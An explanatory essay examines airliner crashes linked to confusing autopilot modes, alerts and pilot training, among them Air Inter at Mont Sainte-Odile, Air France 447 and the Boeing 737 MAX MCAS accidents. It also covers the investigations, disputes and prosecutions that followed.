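On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon hit Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to land on runway 23. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, they accepted runway 05 when they were already very close to the start of its approach. Neither pilot knew the aircraft well; the captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot had 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile*.

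The A320's autopilot had two descent modes. In one, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in the other, a vertical speed in feet per minute. A button switched between the modes, which shared a knob and a small display window. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet a minute. On a 3.3-degree slope it descends 5.8 per cent of that distance, or roughly 820 feet a minute. At 150 knots the figure is about 880. In the other mode, the same two digits command a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as fast and equals a slope of 13 degrees at 140 knots.

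The flight's path fits this explanation. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University, reports that the aircraft began descending at 3,300 feet a minute from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. It hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, nine miles from the beacon, where it should have been at about 4,300. The crew needed to lose 700 feet over those two nautical miles, a slope of about 3.3 degrees, which has the same first two digits as the descent rate they got. At a steady 3,300 feet a minute, the descent would have lasted about 43 seconds.

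That is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not show what the pilots did. According to RVS, the French commission of investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives no definitive account of how the steep descent came about. The best-known explanation is that a pilot entered a number in the wrong mode, but he could also have been in the mode he intended and dialled the wrong number. The commission did not rule out a fault in the control panel either.

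The commission still criticised the design. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reproduces its finding that the layout of the vertical mode controls could have contributed to the accident, whether or not the panel had failed. An investigator can establish that an interface makes a particular mistake more likely without proving that this crew made it.

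The crew also missed the very steep descent, which their altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed regardless of mode. Both men were busy lining up with an unplanned runway. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed in four digits, so that 3,300 no longer resembled 3.3.

### China Airlines 140: a mode the crew could not leave

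On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The display changed to show go-around mode, and the captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The crew therefore knew which mode the aircraft was in, but they did not know what that mode would do or how to disengage it.

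The crew engaged the autopilot with go-around still selected. The first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending, and the autopilot compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, to raise the nose. His push did not disconnect the autopilot, and no alarm warned the crew that the stabiliser was counteracting his input. The stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, near its limit. By the time the captain took over, the aircraft was badly out of balance. When engine power rose, the nose pitched up steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

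In 1996, Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published a single list of causes that covered the crew, the manufacturer and the regulator. The list began with the first officer's slip and included the captain's delay in taking control, the lack of a direct warning, and the pilots' poor understanding of the autopilot, which the Commission linked to unclear passages in Airbus's manual.

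A search for earlier incidents found three between 1985 and 1991 in which crews had fought the autopilot in a similar way, and all had recovered. In 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing firmly on the column, but did not classify it as mandatory. China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The first officer made a mistake with the lever, but Airbus already knew how dangerous it could be for a crew to then fight the autopilot.

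### Asiana 214: a side effect of closing the throttles

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, so he selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. But the crew had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft began to climb towards that altitude.

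The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In the mode then active, this also put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed through the engines, into a state labelled "HOLD", in which it left the levers where he had put them. He believed that the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The target speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft slowed to about 103 before the crew's attempt to climb away took effect.

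The display showed the change, but a pilot could reasonably take the label "HOLD" to mean that the system was holding the speed. The pilot in this case moved the levers to stop the climb and did not intend to switch off speed control, so an audit should mark the transition as uncommanded even though his action caused it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. The NTSB thus treated the design as secondary, although it found that the design made a mode error more likely. An FAA test pilot had raised concerns about the same autothrottle behaviour during testing of the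 Boeing 787 in 2010.

### Air France 447: several changes at once

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's civil aviation accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

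At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and several other systems changed state within seconds. The table shows the audit for the four most important changes.

| Change | What made it | What the crew could see or hear | What the display left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect | Computers, when the measured speeds disagreed | An alarm, then many fault messages in quick succession | Any message that the speeds disagreed |
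| Flight controls lose their protection against stalling | The flight control computers | "PROT LOST" and some small symbols | Exactly which protections had gone |
| Guidance bars vanish, then return in a different mode | The flight director, which the crew had left on | Green bars in the centre of the main display | Any prompt to check the new mode, which appeared only as text |
| Stall warning stops while the aircraft is still stalled | Computers, when measured speed fell below 60 knots | Silence | Any sign that the warning had become unavailable |

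The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the fault screen, called the ECAM, listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Air France trained its crews to use the ECAM to diagnose failures, so the copilot who read the messages aloud was following his training. None of the messages directed him to the right procedure.

The guidance bars belong to the flight director, which shows the pilot how to pitch and bank to follow the selected mode. They returned four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot flying may have followed them, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He could hear the airflow and feel buffeting, the shaking that precedes a stall. His training had associated buffeting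 with excessive speed as well, although on this aircraft it occurs only near a stall.

The BEA presented these beliefs as possibilities, because the flight recorder did not store the position of the guidance bars or the speed shown on the right-hand display, where the pilot flying sat. It recommended that regulators require recorders that capture both, and a camera facing the instrument panel.

### The stall warning that stopped and returned

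A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that measure this angle. By design, the computers reject the sensors' readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, which stops the warning.

The stall warning sounded briefly twice when the autopilot disconnected, then began again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full power but kept raising the nose. The warning stopped just as the captain returned, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Roughly 35 seconds later, the pilot flying lowered the nose. This was correct, but it made the readings valid again, so the warning came back. At least twice he responded to the warning by raising the nose,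 after which the airspeed dropped and the warning stopped. Anyone relying on the alarm to judge his actions would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

This fault probably made the captain's diagnosis much harder, but it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he returned. Experts cited by the Paris appeal court in 2026 disagreed and considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, about its altitude when the warning first stopped. If they were right, the fault mattered more than the BEA believed.

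Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning during those earlier 54 seconds, and their silence needs a separate explanation. The BEA suggested that the two brief warnings at the start had made the stall warning seem unreliable. A musical chord signaling departure from the selected altitude had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The stall speeds were missing from the display, so no specific visual signal confirmed the stall warning.

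Some of the evidence counts against the crew. They recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which includes switching off the flight directors. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague told him several times to descend. The BEA judged that these instructions, though imprecise, would have been enough to control the flight path in the short term if he had fully carried them out.

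The BEA described the accident as a sequence of six events. The first was the loss of consistent speed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do. It listed factors that could explain these events, including the lack of a clear display of the speed disagreement, the absence of high-altitude training in manual flying and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The six events alone would suggest pilot error, but the BEA also recommended that the European regulator review the return of the guidance bars, the design of the stall warning and how the warning behaves at very low speeds.

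### The criminal case over Flight 447

French judges disagreed about whether the companies' failings had caused the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both on 17 April 2023. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), a Reuters report, says the court found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. It also observed that the cockpit display gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft was automatically sending to engineers on the ground.

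The trial court acquitted the companies because it was not certain that their negligence had caused the deaths. The presiding judge, Sylvie Daunis, said, "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense." Prosecutors had concluded during the trial that the evidence was insufficient, but the public prosecutor's office appealed ten days after the verdict.

The appeal hearing ran from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026 the court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The court's separate list of the companies' faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), begins with Airbus's choice of what to show on the ECAM. The judges held that a general message explaining the origin of the failure, shown in its first seconds, would have allowed the crew to react properly. They said Airbus should have added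 such a message after the first incidents in which all three probes failed.

The court also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and not informing airlines adequately. It faulted Air France for its training and its handling of pilots' reports. The court said each fault had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the situation that led to the deaths, and it rejected the defence argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident.

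The two courts therefore disagreed more about causation than about the display. A safety investigator needs less certainty than a criminal judge, because a probable link is enough reason to recommend a clearer message.

The appeal court went further, calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with contributions the same court called indirect, or with the BEA's evidence about the control inputs. The French pilots' union, the SNPL, said more carefully that the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

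The convictions are not final. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and that a second full retrial was possible. Airbus' statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

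### Do trained crews handle these modes safely?

Manufacturers answer criticism of their modes by saying that trained crews use them safely every day. Boeing argued this after the Asiana crash, disputing the NTSB's view that the plane's automation had contributed and citing the system's long record of safe landings. The argument is worth testing, because if nearly everyone copes with a mode, something about the particular operator or flight may explain the failure better than the design does.

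Air France's records allow such a test. Between May 2008 and March 2009, pilots of its A330s and A340s reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude. After the crash, the airline found six more in its recorded flight data. All 15 flights ended safely, although the stall warning sounded on at least seven. In autumn 2008, the airline had interviewed most of the pilots who had reported incidents and concluded that the incidents posed no immediate threat to safety.

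The manufacturers' argument is sound if judged only by outcomes, but the BEA also examined how crews had behaved in incidents of this kind. It found that they repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. They landed safely partly because the A330 stays almost level if the pilot makes only small inputs, so their safe landings don't show that they understood the failure. Two of the Air France captains had warned in their reports that the failure could be destabilising, because crews had to work out what was happening.

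The same record also counts against the pilot flying on Flight 447, because other crews faced the same blocked probes and confusing messages without pulling their aircraft into a stall. A fair account has to include both his unusual control inputs and the fact that other crews often failed to recognise the problem too.

The total number of safe flights is weak evidence about a mode that crews rarely enter by accident. An investigator should ask the manufacturer how many crews have entered it unintentionally, how many of them noticed, and how long they took to notice. Simulator results help only if the pilots did not know what was coming. The copilots of Flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed, but only in a scenario they expected and never at high altitude.

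Industry statements also undermine the claim that mode errors are rare. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the US airlines' trade association, the ATA, as calling for near-term action to prevent "commonly occurring" mode errors. Barshi, writing about automation that surprises its operators, cites research from 1989 to 2024 and concludes that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role.

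The manufacturers' argument is strongest when the operator could have avoided the accident without understanding the mode. On Asiana 214, both pilots' displays showed the airspeed as it fell more than 30 knots below the target, and the pilots could read it without knowing what "HOLD" meant.

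## Examining training through the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Training records show what an operator should have known and what the manufacturer and the employer chose to leave out. Both matter in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. On each flight, one faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, but the Ethiopian pilots had received instructions on how to counter it, so their conduct needs to be judged separately.

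### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

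NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes the version that Boeing delivered:

1. MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. If that reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
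4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.
5. The pilots could stop MCAS for good by setting two other switches to "CUTOUT". This also disconnected their own electric trim and left them with a wheel that they had to turn by hand.

Boeing's early version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a rate of 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took about two seconds in the early version and about nine in the later one.

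The higher limit was more dangerous because MCAS could activate repeatedly. The stabiliser's scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17, and one unit is about one degree. The Ethiopian aircraft's stabiliser was at 4.6 units when MCAS first activated. Two full activations with almost no correction between them would have moved it to 0, but the early version of MCAS would have moved it only to 3.4. A pilot who made brief corrections could therefore end up with the stabiliser further nose-down each time, because every correction allowed MCAS to start again five seconds later.

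### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's engineers classed unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, one that might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload but was less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determined how much protection the design needed. The design used a single sensor and in effect relied on the pilots as its backup. Indonesian investigators later found that mistaken assumptions about pilots had helped to make the single sensor acceptable.

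According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces and would follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten and considered the result catastrophic. One pilot's run can't establish a typical response time, and this one took place before the 2016 revision, but it was a reason to test more pilots. With the delivered version, the stabiliser would be about 1.1 degrees out of position if the pilot responded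 after four seconds, and 2.5 degrees out after ten.

### What the manuals and training told pilots

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It expected a crew facing an unwanted activation to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the stabiliser trim switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS stopped after about nine seconds, or as soon as the pilot trimmed against it, and then started again. A pilot who had learned to look for continuous movement might not have recognised this as a runaway.

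Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX with a computer course and no simulator session. The House committee reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. This promise shows why an investigator should ask who benefited from a decision about training, though it doesn't prove that Boeing's engineers thought it unsafe to omit simulator sessions.

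About a week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on the runaway stabiliser procedure. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described repeated nose-down trim and told crews to leave the stabiliser trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. It said pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before moving the switches, but presented this step as optional, although the outcome for the Ethiopian Airlines crew depended largely on it.

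The Ethiopian investigators noted that the bulletin also omitted the fact that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), a reprint of a Seattle Times article. A crew who knew this and were flying slowly enough could have stopped MCAS by extending the flaps.

### The Lion Air flight that landed

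On 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft from Bali to Jakarta. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had miscalibrated the sensor, and that the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate.

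The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down several times, and the crew countered each movement. The captain set the switches to CUTOUT, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to CUTOUT again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta using manual trim.

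News reports in 2019 credited an off-duty third pilot in the cockpit with identifying the problem and telling the crew to cut the power. This flight shows that a crew could survive the failure without knowing about MCAS. It doesn't show that two pilots would normally manage it, because the third pilot wasn't flying and had more time to watch and think.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages and another warning light. The aircraft's log contained no record of the continuous stick shaker or the use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. The maintenance staff and the next crew therefore lacked the most useful evidence from the flight.

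### Lion Air Flight 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 06:20 the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again.

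The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few activations. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were shorter. The aircraft hit the sea at about 06:32.

The crew could have stopped MCAS at any point in the flight by using the CUTOUT switches, but they did not. Nobody had told them that the software existed, and they were handling the effects of a failure they had not identified. Their six minutes of successful corrections are evidence of some skill in flying the aircraft, but how they shared the work and handed over control also needs explaining.

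### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The table combines the Ethiopian report with the French agency BEA's comments in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The captain was flying. The times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

| Time | What the aircraft did | What the crew did | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor fails; stick shaker has just started | Captain lowers the nose | 5.6 |
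| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | They keep take-off power | 5.6, then 4.6 |
| 05:39:45 | Flaps begin to retract soon afterwards | Captain orders flaps up | 4.6 |
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | Captain reports a flight control problem seconds later | 4.6 |
| About 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose down for nine seconds | Captain pulls hard and trims up for two seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose down again | Captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
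| 05:40:35 | Electric trim loses power | First officer suggests CUTOUT; captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS command has no effect | They keep pulling | 2.3 |
| 05:41:20 | Overspeed warning starts | They do not reduce power | 2.3 |
| 05:41:46 | Manual trim does not work | First officer tries the wheel | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:12 | Electric trim works again | Two very brief trim-up inputs | 2.3 |
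| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose down for five seconds | Crew pull but cannot hold the nose up | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | | |

The captain's corrections were too short. At 05:40:22 his nine seconds of electric trim interrupted MCAS about two seconds early and reversed the roughly seven seconds of trim it had applied. At that rate, reversing the first activation would have taken nearly 12 seconds, but he trimmed for only two. When the crew cut power to the electric trim, the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the captain was pulling with about 80 pounds of force.

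The crew had also left the engines at take-off power. As the aircraft accelerated, the air loads on the tail grew until the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel. The electric trim then came back on, contrary to the FAA's instruction, and MCAS activated for the last time. The flight recorder did not store the positions of the CUTOUT switches, so investigators inferred them from whether trim commands moved the stabiliser.

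### The alerts in the test and in flight

Boeing tested the hazard in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS activation. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause an activation. HeraldNet reports that the participants were highly trained test pilots who faced a single alert. The table shows what the test left out, based on the NTSB's account of the three flights.

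| Sign of trouble | Boeing's test | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted nose-down trim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed disagreement message | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Altitude disagreement message | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

These signs called for different procedures. The stick shaker indicated a stall, which required the crew to lower the nose. The airspeed message called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the moving trim wheel for the runaway stabiliser procedure. Later in the Ethiopian flight, the stick shaker warned the crew that they were too slow while a clacking noise warned them that they were too fast. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly on the Lion Air aircraft.

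The Ethiopian investigators maintained that neither disagreement message appeared on Flight 302. The recorder did not capture such messages, so the NTSB and the BEA relied on calculations and simulator tests, which indicated that both had appeared within seconds of the stick shaker activating. The dispute matters less for judging the crew because even the BEA thought the pilots had probably not seen the messages, though an investigator would still need to find out why.

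In a statement accompanying the agency's 2019 recommendations, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots' responses had differed from what Boeing and the FAA expected. This conclusion is about the assumption, and the agency stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### How the investigators and Boeing explained the crashes

Boeing's early statements focused on the procedure. In November 2018, after Indonesia's preliminary report, it pointed out that the crew on 28 October had used the CUTOUT switches, and that the report did not state whether the crew of Flight 610 had. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that Boeing had a duty to eliminate the risk from MCAS, but later that month he said that in some cases crews had not "completely" followed the procedures. Both points about the crews were accurate, but they omitted that Boeing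 had decided not to tell pilots about MCAS and had failed to test how pilots would respond to the full set of alerts.

When Indonesia published its final report that October, Boeing (2019) commended the investigators' efforts to establish the facts. The report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Soerjanto Tjahjono, the head of the investigating committee, said the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to Antara, Indonesia's national news agency. But he also told reporters that "everything points back to the manufacturer" and to how MCAS gained approval (The Phnom Penh Post).

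Ethiopia's final report, released in December 2022, named MCAS as the probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces its wording, and AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* gives the NTSB's proposed alternative.

| Body | Main explanation | Crew and airline |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian investigators, 2019 | Mistaken assumptions about pilots, a single sensor and missing guidance, among nine factors | Poor handling of the workload and checklists, with weaknesses already seen in training; gaps in maintenance and the log |
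| US House committee, 2020 | Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency; grossly insufficient FAA oversight | Not the focus of its inquiry |
| Ethiopian investigators, 2022 | Repeated MCAS activation after a false sensor reading | None among the causes or contributing factors |
| NTSB, 2022 | MCAS activation together with the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust | The airline had not prepared its crews for the failure |
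| BEA, 2023 | MCAS, with the crew's actions also playing a part | Missed procedures, poor communication and inadequate checks on learning |

All five identified MCAS or Boeing's design assumptions as central. They differed mainly on how much the conduct of the Ethiopian crew and airline helped explain the crash.

### The case against the pilots and airlines

Some American commentators and politicians blamed foreign pilots. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said at a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergencies. The evidence for his claim about national training standards is weaker than the evidence for specific failings by the crews and airlines involved.

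The Indonesian findings support part of the criticism. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators cited poor pilot training as well as the design. The accident crew's difficulties with manual flying, checklists and communication had appeared in their earlier training, so Lion Air had information it could have acted on.

The BEA found that before MCAS activated, the Ethiopian crew should have responded to the stick shaker by disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot reduced the power. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* adds that both pilots had recently taken refresher training covering the failures in the first moments of the flight.

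The first officer had only 300 flying hours according to the BEA, or 361 according to the Seattle Times. American rules generally require 1,500 hours before a pilot can fly for an airline. The BEA thought he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. Yet according to the published transcript, he was the one who suggested moving the switches to CUTOUT, about 35 seconds after the first MCAS activation, although he did not suggest correcting the trim first.

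Ethiopian Airlines had sent the new instructions to its pilots through Logipad, an electronic document system. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the BEA's objection that the airline could not tell through Logipad whether crews had read and understood them. Regulators had required airlines to distribute the instructions but had not required formal training. The airline therefore complied, but a cautious employer could also have had its pilots practise the procedure in a simulator that reproduced the failure.

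The Ethiopian investigators replied that the stick shaker and a rapid series of inconsistent signals could have left the crew completely unable to understand what was happening. They also criticised the training that Boeing recommended. Pilots usually practised stalls with the autothrottle already off, and the training did not cover a stall warning during departure. This may explain why the crew left the autothrottle on, but not why they did not reduce power after the overspeed warning began.

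Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on Flight 302, argued that the procedures were so complicated that a pilot was bound to get something wrong. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose niece also died, objected to criticism of the crew that ignored the stress and the many alerts. The BEA had some evidence to support criticism of the crew. Pilots in its simulator sessions found it instinctive to keep trimming until the forces eased, but they were taking part in an accident investigation and probably expected trouble.

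No American airline crew is known to have faced the same failure in flight, so Graves was comparing real crews with imagined ones. The pilot who responded slowly in the 2012 simulator test worked for Boeing. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the House committee that he had struggled with a simulation of the failure even though he knew what was coming. These examples make it unlikely that nationality explains the crashes, though they don't excuse the Ethiopian crew's handling of engine power.

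### Why the NTSB objected to Ethiopia's report

The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the role of MCAS, and said so again in January 2023 when it published further objections (NTSB, 2023). But it believed the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures, even with MCAS pushing the nose down. It wanted the investigators to examine why the crew had not done so, because the answer might reveal weaknesses in training that other airlines shared.

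The NTSB's most serious complaint was about the cockpit transcript. Aviation Week reports that the agency accused the Ethiopian bureau of removing important statements and adding commentary after the international team had agreed on an original version. The BEA said the missing passages would have shown the first officer's difficulties. If so, readers of the official report cannot properly judge how the two pilots worked together.

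The agencies also disagreed about the sensor. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB and the BEA concluded that an object, probably a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The BEA based this on wind tunnel tests and an analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, and gave the results to the Ethiopian bureau in September 2019. The NTSB complained that nobody had searched the ground beneath the point of failure for bird remains. The evidence for a bird strike is stronger, but the design was still at fault, because an airliner has to survive a bird breaking one sensor.

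Each side had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian bureau belonged to a government that also owned the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, told the Seattle Times that the NTSB was "somewhat compelled" to consider an American manufacturer's views, although he thought facts determined its conclusions. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB is more persuasive because France, home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, had little reason to protect Boeing.

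De Luis feared that this dispute would make pilot error seem as important as the design. His concern was reasonable, but if a report leaves out the crew's actions, other airlines could make the same mistakes in training. A complete report would have explained both the software and the crew's response to it.

### The prosecutions of Forkner and Boeing

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. He had dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. In messages from November 2016, he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator. Prosecutors alleged that he had learned MCAS had been expanded to operate at lower speeds and concealed this from the FAA, which let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manuals.

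Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not properly informed him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of wire fraud. The acquittal doesn't prove that anyone deliberately chose him to take the blame.

Boeing had already settled its own case in January 2021, when the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution in return for payments of more than $2.5 billion. Boeing admitted in the agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. The department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The House committee, by contrast, traced the failures to decisions across the company and to the regulator.

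In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal, as Fortune (2025) recounts. The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. It required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and let the company choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, according to the Justice Department.

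Families of the victims challenged both agreements. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that the department had not violated their rights. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), their lawyer objected that the same court had rejected an earlier challenge as premature and was now rejecting this one as too late. Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court refused in May to rehear the case and said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. Boeing has therefore not faced a criminal trial on the allegations.

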